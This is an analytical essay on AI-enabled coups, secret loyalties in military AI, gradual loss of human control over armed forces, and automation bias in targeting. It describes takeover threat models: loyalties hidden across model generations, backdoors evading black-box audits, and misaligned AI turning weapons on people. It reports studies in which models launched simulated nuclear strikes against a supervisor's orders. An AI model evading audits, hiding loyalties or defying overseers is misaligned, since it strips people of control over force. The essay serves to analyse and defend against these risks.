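The most developed version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group, usually by force or the threat of it. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI could remove this protection. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers.

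An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution it serves. Even a very simple machine can have it. Suppose an army has ten thousand drones, each with its own operator who selects its targets, so no one person commands them all. If the army then links the drones to one console that only the president can use, and nothing in the system checks his orders, the drones have singular loyalty to him, even though they are no more intelligent than before.

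A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent master. A system with a fully developed secret loyalty would look after its hidden master's interests even in situations nobody had planned for, as a human spy does, whereas an ordinary backdoor makes software do a fixed thing when it receives a particular signal. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are the people most likely to create secret loyalties. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, its chief executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would build it into its successor, and eventually a descendant might run military equipment, with few humans in a position to notice the loyalty.

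Exclusive access means a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. It can arise even if the army has no robots. Rising costs may leave only one or two developers at the frontier, and AI that speeds up AI research may turn a lead of months into a much larger one. Inside the company, security rules would keep most employees away from the most dangerous capabilities, but the chief executive or a senior official could insist on an exemption. Secret loyalties would then be easier to hide, because auditors would have weaker AI than the person they were investigating.

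The report describes four ways in which somebody could turn these advantages into military control:

- **Flawed command structure.** The armed forces openly adopt machines that put one person's orders first, and that person orders a coup.
- **Secret loyalties.** The machines pass the military's tests and later obey someone outside the chain of command.
- **Hacking.** Someone with much better cyber capabilities than the defenders disables many machines and takes over others. This becomes more likely if one company's AI has designed most of them, since they may share the same weaknesses.
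- **Hidden build-up.** Someone uses AI and automated factories to produce a private force before the state can react.

Of the four routes, a flawed command structure needs the least new technology, and its main obstacles are political. The hidden build-up needs the most, and Davidson has said that taking power this way relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligent AI. Its factories would also be hard to conceal because they use land, electricity and materials. But the hidden build-up is the only route that could work against a state whose own army remained human.

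Hadshar puts less weight on robot armies than the report's scenarios might suggest. She told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that she was very concerned about military seizures of power but did not mainly picture people building robot armies. She expects AI-rich companies and governments to turn the public against their opponents and make deals with other powerful groups, until elections still take place but matter little.

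### How part of an army could be enough

A coup plotter does not have to outgun the whole army. Davidson explained why in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to kill their colleagues, and each wants to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they call the generals together and declare that everyone in the room has already agreed. If nobody objects, each general takes the others' silence as proof that they agreed.

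An army may side with the plotters in this way even if most of its members prefer the old government, because nobody can safely find out what the rest think. Davidson estimates that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10 percent of the machines if the other 90 percent do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Machines would also help a plotter before the coup. To recruit a tenth of a human army, he has to approach people who may report him, and his recruits may refuse to act during the coup, as the KGB's commandos did in Moscow in 1991. If the machines already obey him, he doesn't need to recruit those soldiers.

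But robots are worse than soldiers at showing the rest of the army that a coup has support in its ranks, which is one part of Singh's process. When a battalion of men surrounds the parliament, other soldiers learn that some of their colleagues have joined the coup. If everyone knows that the president can command the robots by himself, their presence is no evidence that any human unit supports him. He would have to rely more on fear, or on false reports that the army had already sided with him.

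Yevgeny Prigozhin's mutiny in Russia shows how far a small force can get when other troops don't intervene. In June 2023 his mercenaries took over a military headquarters in Rostov and drove most of the way to Moscow while most regular units stood aside. But almost nobody important joined him, and he gave up within about a day. A column of robots would have had no families to worry about, but it would still have arrived in a capital full of officials waiting to see who won.

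### Would armies hand over that much force?

Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought expect armies to be cautious about full autonomy. They think competition will overcome this caution, especially if AI speeds up weapons research so much that an army that waits cannot catch up. In a war, or under the threat of one, a government may decide that poorly tested robots are the lesser danger, since warnings about coups would sound speculative by comparison.

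Recent American policy gives this some support. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on the use of its products, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The decision shows that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using such weapons, but not that it intends to replace its soldiers.

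The kind of work an army automates matters as much as the amount. Drones that hunt vehicles near a front are of limited use for holding a ministry or detaining a parliament, which is closer to police work. A plotter could use them to threaten a building or kill the people inside, but he would then find it harder to present himself as the lawful government. For this reason, Davidson expects a president with a robot army to use as little force as possible. The president would ignore the courts a little more each month, and send machines to clear a protest only when he had to.

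Robots still depend on human mechanics and loaders, who could walk out or quietly break something, and this is a serious objection to some versions of the argument. Such resistance would not stop a two-day coup by machines that were already charged and loaded, but it could well stop the ruler from running the country afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread opposition across society. Forethought replies that AI workers could replace strikers and even the ruler's own supporters, but that would require a largely automated economy as well as machine forces.

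### Would the machines obey a person or the law?

Robot forces could come to obey one person without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a state in a tense stand-off with a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Existing military systems follow instructions, and their human operators judge whether those instructions are legal, so a government that changed nothing would get obedient machines.

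Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but that he could not be confident its text, read line by line, would outlaw a robot army loyal to the president personally. Its drafters assumed soldiers would be human and could read the document and take an oath to it.

Opponents can at least resist an open demand for personal obedience. Legislators can refuse to pay for the machines, officials can resign, and newspapers can ask what the president wants them for. How well this protects a country depends on how strong those people are. Davidson thinks Russia and China are at very high risk because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

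Making AI systems secretly loyal to one person avoids the public argument, but the systems would still have to pass military procurement checks. Armies already worry about foreign spies in their supply chains. Davidson concedes that they would use hundreds of specialised systems in different equipment rather than put one general-purpose AI in charge of everything, and that contractors would review the designs with their own people and software. A company's AI would have to plant a hidden means of control throughout these systems without anyone noticing, and he accepts that this may be impossible.

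He counters that the tampering could happen inside an AI company long before any military inspector arrived, and that several contractors might all use that company's AI to design their weapons. So the danger depends heavily on how far ahead one company gets. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each held the top score on a well-known test of scientific knowledge, and the same three still make the strongest public models. If rivals stay this close, auditors can use AI about as good as the AI they are checking.

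A plotter also has to trust the machines. A coup is hard to rehearse, and robots that misread an order or shot the wrong people could quickly make it fail. A plotter who suspected that an AI system had aims of its own would be foolish to give it an army. But the plotter may not suspect this, and Davidson argues that the coup could then go ahead and the machines could later remove the person they had put in power. Unreliable machines would deter careful people, who seldom attempt coups, more than reckless ones.

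### Would anyone step in?

If the army's robots moved on the capital, rival services such as the navy, the police or a national guard might resist, perhaps with machines of their own. Forethought replies that these services would face the same coordination problem, since rivals that cannot tell who is winning will tend to wait. A hacker could add to the confusion by disabling the rivals' equipment or sending them false messages.

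This answer is weaker if the rivals have decided in advance what they will do. A convincing radio broadcast may change the minds of a human garrison, but it may be much less effective against software that accepts a new commander only with the legislature's approval. The machinery that helps a plotter could therefore help defenders too, depending on how engineers programmed it years earlier.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, and called the number "very made up". He started by supposing that two uncertain steps might each have a 40 percent chance, which gives 16 percent for both, then wondered whether to go higher because either a president or a company could attempt a coup. The calculation shows how he thinks about the problem, but it should not persuade anyone who doubts the steps.

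### Should a military machine refuse orders?

In a 2024 dissent, US Supreme Court justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president who orders the Navy's Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, point out that the sailors would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president was immune from prosecution. They use the term "AI henchmen" for systems that would carry out such an order out of loyalty to their user. The threat of punishment, such as prison, restrains human officials but would not deter these systems.

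*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) moves the case to 2032. A president who is losing an election uses an AI adviser to pass a secret order to a team of military AI agents, which kill her opponent and make it look like the work of foreign hackers. A whole unit of people knows about the crime in Sotomayor's version, but here the president may be the only human who does, which would leave no one to refuse the order or leak it.

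One proposed remedy is to require AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. Because the law now places duties on persons, the proposal would give AI agents legal duties without giving them a person's rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a possible model in Spanish law, which already recognises entities without legal personality.

Machines can probably understand enough law to recognize illegal orders. On one benchmark, GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly in 82 percent of cases, although it recalled the rules correctly only 59 percent of the time, and models have improved greatly since. But a model that understands the law may still not obey it under pressure from a commander-in-chief. OpenAI and Anthropic already instruct their models to avoid illegal acts, though O'Keefe et al. say it is unclear how well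 the models comply.

Countries disagree about when a soldier should refuse an order. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard contrast the United States, where a soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, with Germany, where orders must respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. A robot built to the American standard would carry out some degrading orders that one built to the German standard would refuse. Grimal and Pollard propose "robot rules of engagement" that require several stages of checking before a machine disobeys an order.

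#### Who decides what is unlawful?

Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders robots to close the legislature. His lawyers call the order lawful, one court disagrees, and a higher court has not ruled. In an appendix, Forethought considers three ways to settle such a case and finds problems with each.

The machines could follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, but the writer may have had intentions that no one else could detect. They could defer to a committee or a court, but its members could then stage a coup themselves. If a supreme court announced that it would now govern the country, human soldiers would probably ignore it, but fully deferential machines would obey. The machines could also interpret the rules on their own, but someone might then find an unforeseen loophole. Davidson prefers a compromise in which the machines predict what the judges would decide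 if acting in good faith. This is sensible but vague, and the most important cases will be those in which people accuse the judges of bad faith.

A plotter with a loyal tenth of the force needs the rest to stand aside, and machines told to do nothing whenever the law is unclear would do so. But a machine that intervened against the plotter would have to pick a side in a constitutional crisis by its own judgement, which many people would find as alarming as the coup. Refusal can keep a machine from taking part in a crime, but somebody still has to stop the people who do take part. It seems wise to leave the decision to intervene with human units strong enough to act on it.

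#### Orders that are lawful but wrong

The law is also a poor guide to which orders soldiers have refused. General Xu's superiors in Beijing were enforcing martial law that the government had declared, and a machine that followed Chinese law might have carried out the order Xu refused. Requiring a force to obey the law does little to restrain a dictator who writes the laws.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, identify a similar gap in the laws of war, which permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. They cite George Orwell, who wrote that he held his fire in the Spanish Civil War because the enemy soldier he could have shot was holding up his trousers as he ran. Shooting him would have been lawful, so a weapon that used force whenever the law allowed would have done it. They argue that replacing soldiers with such weapons removes a human choice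 on which the humanity of war depends.

Engineers could program weapons to show more restraint than the law requires, but only if the government buying them wanted that. Shany and Shereshevsky would reply that restraint programmed in advance is not a choice. It would still protect the man with the trousers, or a crowd in a square, nearly as well as a person's decision not to shoot.

A machine can also follow the law too strictly. Davidson's interviewer observed that the United States exists because colonists broke British law, and asked whether AI should have stopped them. Davidson agreed that a country that automates its army will build some answer to such questions into its machines, perhaps without meaning to. Human soldiers answer them badly and unpredictably, but a later generation may answer differently.

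#### What a commander loses

A weapon that can refuse unlawful orders has both benefits and drawbacks for an officer. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel argues that a person does not comply with the law merely because a machine prevents them from breaking it. Nobody would praise a driver's restraint if the car could not exceed the speed limit. Holland Michel warns that as machines take over more of these legal judgements, commanders lose the capacity to follow the law deliberately, as they are legally expected to do.

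That loss seems worth accepting to prevent a massacre. Unpredictability may be the greater problem in practice. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) emphasises that the laws of war require commanders to be able to foresee the effects of their weapons. A platoon that depends on a robot's covering fire also needs to know when the robot will withhold it. As a partial remedy, the same publication suggests using the records that AI systems can keep of the information they used and the options they rejected. A court could learn more from such records than from a frightened lieutenant's memory, provided the suspect could not edit them.

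### Safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought recommends that armies buy their autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that no single one could subvert enough of them for a coup. The suppliers would also need to use AI from different developers, because otherwise their systems could all run on the same AI. Davidson also suggests putting two companies' systems in the same robot, one to control it and another that can shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both. But the robot would then stop whenever either system made a mistake, which troops under fire may not tolerate.

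Audits are the main defence against secret loyalties, but they work badly when auditors see only a model's answers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that small hidden loyalties, which researchers had trained into test models, could escape such audits. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the inside of the model, its training data and the code that produced it. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that later tampering would show. Davidson adds that companies could deposit copies with a trusted body, so that a plotter could not destroy the evidence and the body could test the models again years later with better tools.

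An army could limit any one person's command by keeping its existing hierarchy and putting junior officers in charge of small groups of machines. A general who wanted to use ten thousand robots would then need the cooperation of many human subordinates, each of whom could refuse. Alternatively, the machines could act as one large force, but only after several senior people had approved the order, and a court might also have a veto. Junior officers seem the better protection because there are more of them and they are harder to replace quietly, but automation is supposed to reduce the need for them.

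Forethought more tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing at a country's own citizens, so that human troops would have to deal with any domestic uprising. It also proposes a remote off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. Whoever holds that switch can disarm the country, so a foreign enemy would want it, as would a plotter whose own machines had no such switch.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that the US Congress refuse to fund government AI agents until officials show, by an agreed test, that the agents obey the law. Congress controls the money, so a president could not easily drop this condition alone. The president might still claim that it intrudes on his authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that they want a stronger answer to this claim.

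A powerful leader might remove any of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that some would be hard to remove without the consent of other powerful people, and that many leaders are opportunists who would attempt a coup only if they had an easy chance. The second point is persuasive, and it is also a reason to install the safeguards before anyone knows which leaders they will constrain.

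Replies to *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, raised a more cynical worry. Leaders who take the danger seriously might use it as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that anyone who does seize power will be on their side. Oversight shared between parties and branches of government would make this harder, but only if those parties and branches are able to refuse.

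Many countries have neither. Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies. When AXRP asked Davidson about autocracies, he said that the problem sometimes felt "a bit hopeless". He thought democracies could decline to sell autocracies the technology, but that this would only buy time until China built its own and sold it to the other autocracies.

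## How control can be lost without a coup

A country could adopt every safeguard against coups and still lose control of its armed forces. Ministers would keep signing orders and generals would keep passing them on, but machines would supply the facts and options and carry out whatever was chosen, leaving the people in charge with less and less to decide. This would be a case of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over institutions by small steps as AI replaces the people in them, without anyone seizing power.

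Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens influence a government by voting, but also because it needs them to pay taxes, run its administration and serve as soldiers, who might refuse its orders. Automation reduces that dependence, and better surveillance could let police break up a protest movement before it draws a crowd. Elections might continue and crime might even fall, while citizens lost the means to put pressure on a government that ignored them.

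Control can be lost without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rivals do, because software does clerks' work more cheaply, and because machines under proper control don't take bribes or build a following of their own. A ruler who values control may therefore automate sooner.

They compare such a state to an oil state, which depends less on its taxpayers. Norway fits this comparison badly, because it has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remains thoroughly democratic, probably because it was already a democracy when it found oil. Institutions can evidently survive after a state loses some of the dependence on its citizens that helped to create them. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and staffs its army with them, so it is only a partial test.

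### What counts as meaningful human control

In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a UN conference the same month ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States have never agreed on what "meaningful human control" means. Here, a person has such control over a use of force if she knows enough about the target and the likely effects to judge them, has the time and authority to refuse, and can rely on the machine to carry out her decision.

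*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) proposes a similar test for governments that depend on computing infrastructure run by AI. Whoever is in control must have an accurate enough view of the situation and be able to send an order that the system accepts as genuine, get it carried out in time, and check the result with evidence that doesn't come entirely from the system. The paper calls legal authority without these abilities "nominal control".

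A person can be in the loop, with the authority to refuse a strike, and still lack meaningful control over it. Suppose a captain receives a recommendation to bomb a house. Her screen shows a photograph, a map and a score of 87 out of 100. She checks that the person in the photograph is a man and approves the strike after twenty seconds. She doesn't know why the software chose him, so the only mistake she could have caught was a target who wasn't a man. If he wasn't a militant but the same software later reports that he was, she won't learn of the error afterwards either.

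The operator's control over the strike depends less on the twenty seconds than on whether she would have refused a bad target. If she had spent the morning reading a file on the house, she could approve the strike in two seconds with far better control. A naval officer who lets the ship's guns fire at an incoming missile may have only three seconds, but the radar shows her nearly everything she needs to know. An army could test the operator by slipping false targets into her queue during exercises and counting how many she approves, as airports test screeners with images of guns on X-ray screens.

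Something like the captain's case may have happened in Gaza. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham, describes officers who approved AI-generated targets in as little as twenty seconds, mainly checking a demographic characteristic. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. It says the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

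If they are right, a person did make the important choice, but made it once for a whole class of targets. A commander who accepts a system that is wrong one time in ten, and bombs two hundred of the targets it selects, has accepted about twenty mistaken strikes without looking at any of them. This is a real form of control, and a court could hold the commander responsible for it, but it doesn't protect a family whose house is selected by mistake unless somebody also checks that target before the strike.

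### Decisions faster than people can follow

Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly cut the time needed to get information to senior commanders from hours or days to minutes. American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

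One officer who spends twenty seconds reviewing each of two hundred targets finishes in just over an hour. If each target needs half an hour, the review takes a hundred hours, which thirteen officers could complete in one eight-hour shift. An army that had cut its staff from two thousand to twenty could easily add thirteen more. So when officers approve strikes on buildings in seconds, the cause is often a decision about staffing and pace that somebody could reverse.

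Air defence leaves much less choice, and so would a battle in which both sides' machines reacted to each other. Something similar happened on a small scale in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge and rebound, mostly within about half an hour. Prices began to recover after an exchange halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. No outside body could pause a battle between two hostile armies in this way, so commanders would have to build pauses into their own systems beforehand and trust the enemy to do the same.

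### Relying on the machine's advice

Even with enough time to decide, a person may accept whatever the machine recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), it contributed to two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missiles killed three people. The Patriot's identification system failed, and its crews worked in an organisation that usually left the automatic settings on.

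People can also trust machines too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system.

Horowitz and Kahn tested these tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 20 percent changed their answer after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16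 percent for those with the most. The pattern suggests that people with moderate knowledge of AI defer to it most, though changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often correct.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked at the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice against a printed guide. They estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested. The comparison is the best available evidence that training helps, although the cadets did much better in the practice rounds and may differ from civilians in other ways.

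The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about as often as civilians. This figure is doubtful because it is based on 516 trials, roughly as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. It therefore probably includes trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Good judgement is harder in a wartime headquarters than in a twelve-minute survey. The cadets got wrong advice about half the time, whereas an officer might see good recommendations for months before a bad one arrives. A research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. As targeting software improves, officers may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining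 mistakes. Kahn and colleagues add that training won't help much if an army's procedures call for more trust in the software than it deserves.

### Skills that nobody practises

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an "erosion of control" that begins with AI writing emails and ends with AI running supply chains too large for anyone to follow. Each step saves time or money and makes the next harder to avoid, because only more AI can keep up with the work AI already does. Eventually people "lose the skills needed to reassert command", and switching the machines off would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. They argue that removing AI from the military would leave a country outmatched, so its government would have to keep relying on automated defences whether or not it trusted them.

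Kulveit and colleagues give no data for the loss of skill, but armed forces have lost skills to machines before. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because satellites had made it seem pointless, then brought it back in 2015 for fear that an enemy could disrupt GPS. Reviving it was fairly easy because textbooks and older officers were still around. The skill of picking targets or planning a division's supplies is harder to restore, since officers learn it as juniors by doing the dull work that software now takes over. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to begin before the software takes over, because institutions stop training people for jobs that they expect to automate.

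Without those skills, a minister cannot tell whether a list of options is complete. Sahoo and Shenk describe officials who "keep signatures" while infrastructure run by machines determines which policies are possible. For example, a president might choose between three plans for a blockade after logistics software had already moved ships and fuel in a way that ruled out a fourth.

Rulers have lost control to human planners too. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the German army east against Russia and leave France alone. Moltke told him that nobody could improvise the movement of millions of men, and the army went west. A German railway general later argued in a book that the trains could have gone east. The Kaiser could have consulted him but didn't do so in time. A president whose planning staff had shrunk to a few people supervising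 software might have no such expert to ask.

Sahoo and Shenk also analyzed a small model of the computing systems that a government might depend on in an emergency. In the model, several AI agents, each acting within its permissions, could together undo a lawful order to stop a program, though none could do so alone from the model's normal starting state. Inspectors who checked each agent separately from that state would find nothing wrong. Sahoo and Shenk did the analysis by hand, ran no experiment, and drew no political conclusions from it. The model is mainly useful as a warning against certifying military software one product at a time.

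### Would the slower state lose?

All of this is harder to resist if slowing down puts a country in danger, as Borretti argues in his essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*. He assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. People would then be the slowest part of a government that also used machines. They would have a fraction of the information available to the machines, and they would need sleep, so an AI could organise a counter-attack before the country's leaders were awake. States that took people out of decisions would beat states that kept them in, much as an army with radios beats one that relies on bicycle messengers. The remaining leaders would be ceremonial, choosing from lists drawn up by machines that could predict their choice.

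Borretti considers the objection that open societies have usually outcompeted autocracies. He replies that all the competitors so far were human. He argues that Churchill, Stalin and Mao resembled one another far more than any of them would resemble a superintelligent machine, and that a democracy of apes would lose to an autocracy of humans. His reply depends on machines surpassing humans by about as much as humans surpass apes. If the gap is smaller, the habits that help democracies correct their mistakes could still matter a good deal.

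Conquest has very rarely eliminated a state since 1945, but Borretti's argument also treats states as if war regularly eliminated the unfit. A slower country can survive through allies, distance or nuclear weapons. Speed also matters less for the most important decisions. A cabinet can take a week over a ceasefire offer while software shoots down drones every night. Borretti's conclusion therefore holds only if machines also judge better than the cabinet, and the cabinet would rather hand over the decision than take their advice.

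But governments can change course without being conquered. If they believe that a rival's machines would defeat them, they will copy the rival, even if the belief is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues accept that laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, but they regard such laws as stopgaps. The more burdensome a rule is, the stronger the reason to evade it, and a country that obeys it alone may fall behind. This seems right for air defence but less convincing for the thirteen officers, who would be almost no burden to an army.

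### Machines that turn on people

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned system that controls weapons could use them against its own side or civilians, and might do so suddenly even if officers had supervised it carefully. People can also lose control gradually when no system is misaligned. Sahoo and Shenk point out that an AI system can escape from a laboratory without affecting who governs, while machines that obey a faction can leave the lawful government powerless.

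Automating armies and police makes misalignment more dangerous because it gives the AI weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that escapes its developers and then has to gain a physical foothold by hacking household and factory robots. An AI that already ran an army could skip that stage. It also wouldn't have to deceive or persuade human troops, who might follow forged orders for a day but would soon question them. The shared weaknesses that a hacker could exploit could also make many weapons misbehave at once. The human units best placed to fight back might by then be small, out of practice and supplied by the same machines.

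There is some evidence that language models can be reckless with simulated weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4, played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study by Xu and colleagues, some of twelve newer models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't prevent it. These models date from 2023 to 2025, and they may have treated the exercise as fiction. It is hard to tell from these results how often a current system would disobey, but they are a good reason not to rely on an instruction as the only safeguard.

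### Armies that want to stay in charge

The people who will use military AI are warier of it than the public is. Military officers spend their careers learning to command, and they dislike weapons that behave unpredictably. In the West Point survey, cadets who rejected the statement that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who accepted it by 6.9 percentage points. Among the civilians, more accepted it than rejected it, by 26.6 points.

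An army that is wary of losing control can still buy a system that doesn't allow it to keep control. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to an imaginary AI targeting system. The programme's manager must follow the Pentagon's general policy on responsible AI, but the purchasing rules contain no fixed step for verifying, before development goes ahead, that people will be technically able to oversee the system. The Pentagon could add a compulsory check cheaply and without waiting for a treaty.

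Careless automation in war harms the army that uses it. An army whose missiles shoot down its own aircraft, as the Patriots did, has a strong motive to put people back in control, and Ukraine's 28 armed robots lost to an enemy that had its own drones. If competition eliminates slow states, it should also eliminate states that trust bad machines. This pressure is probably the main reason full autonomy is still rare at the front, and it may last for years in messy work such as assaulting a trench. But it protects people only while the machines are unreliable, and it works best against failures that lose battles. An army may never face the same pressure to fix a targeting system that wins battles while killing too many civilians.

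The most hopeful objection is that AI could strengthen oversight. A second system could examine all two hundred targets overnight and send the captain the twelve that look wrong, with reasons. She could do more good by spending an hour on each of the worst than by glancing at everything. The *Vincennes* disaster is a reminder that machines should sometimes be used to check people's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that if human review depends on yet more AI, people may not regain much control. Whether they do depends on how the army arranges the review. A contractor that checks its own targeting software has a conflict of interest. A separate checker could leave the captain with more control than she would have had with paper files if it were built on a different model, tested with planted errors and overseen by somebody other than the commander who wants the strikes.

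## Whether machine forces would reduce the human cost of coercion

A government could keep firm control of its machines and still hurt more people with them than it now does with soldiers and police. The human cost of coercion here includes deaths among the people who use force, deaths among the people they use it on (including bystanders), injury and fear on either side, and the freedom people lose when they submit without a fight. A wrecked power station counts only for its effects on people, such as patients in a hospital that loses electricity.

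A count of deaths leaves out much of the human cost of coercion. *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, describes people in north-west Pakistan who avoided gatherings and kept children home from school because of the American drones overhead, even though on most days no drone fired. The people who use force also suffer in ways the count misses. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin writes that a third of Israel's casualties in the 1973 war were psychiatric.

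### Lives that machines could save

Machine forces would most obviously reduce casualties among soldiers. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that states have a moral duty to use drones where these reduce the risk to their own personnel. Similarly, a fire chief who can send a robot into a burning warehouse, and expects it to do the job as well, shouldn't send a firefighter. The duty applies only if the mission is justified. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

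Strawser doesn't extend this defence to drones that choose their own targets. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, he insists that a morally responsible person has to take part in the decision. Autonomy would add little protection for a pilot who already sits in Nevada, but it could save lives in Ukraine, where drone crews work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them.

Arkin argues that robots could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unclear who is in front of it. Fear and anger don't affect its decisions. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and combine reports from many sources before shooting. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes.

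He supports this with a survey of American troops in Iraq that the US Army's Surgeon General published in 2006. About 10 percent admitted mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly destroying their property. About 17 percent thought that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

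The survey is good evidence that anger leads to abuse, but it doesn't measure the share of civilian deaths that anger causes. An officer who approves the bombing of a house with a family next door may be calm. Arkin also lists colder motives for killing civilians, such as punishing a population or getting rid of future fighters, and calls such thinking alien to artificial intelligence. That may be true of the machines, but a ruler with those motives can give the order, and the machines can carry it out without sharing them.

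Some of Arkin's evidence suggests the opposite. He cites S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian, who reported that only 15 percent of 400 men he asked about fighting in the Second World War had fired at the enemy during an engagement, though 80 percent had had the chance. Later historians have doubted how Marshall got his numbers. If the figures are even roughly right, soldiers' reluctance to shoot has saved many lives, and replacing soldiers with robots would remove that protection.

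In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expects robots to outperform soldiers first in narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states, working alongside human troops, and "not soon and not easily". Engineers would have to teach them to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. He supports a moratorium until the machines meet international standards. Policing a hostile city is very different from the narrow situations he describes, so his argument offers little reassurance about using machines to rule a population.

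Robots' expendability is probably the feature that could save the most lives. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) recounts how an American patrol in Afghanistan came under fire from rifles and rocket-propelled grenades and asked for artillery. Headquarters refused because civilians were too close, and allowed only smoke to cover the patrol's retreat. If the patrol had consisted of robots, headquarters could have refused the artillery without risking a soldier's life.

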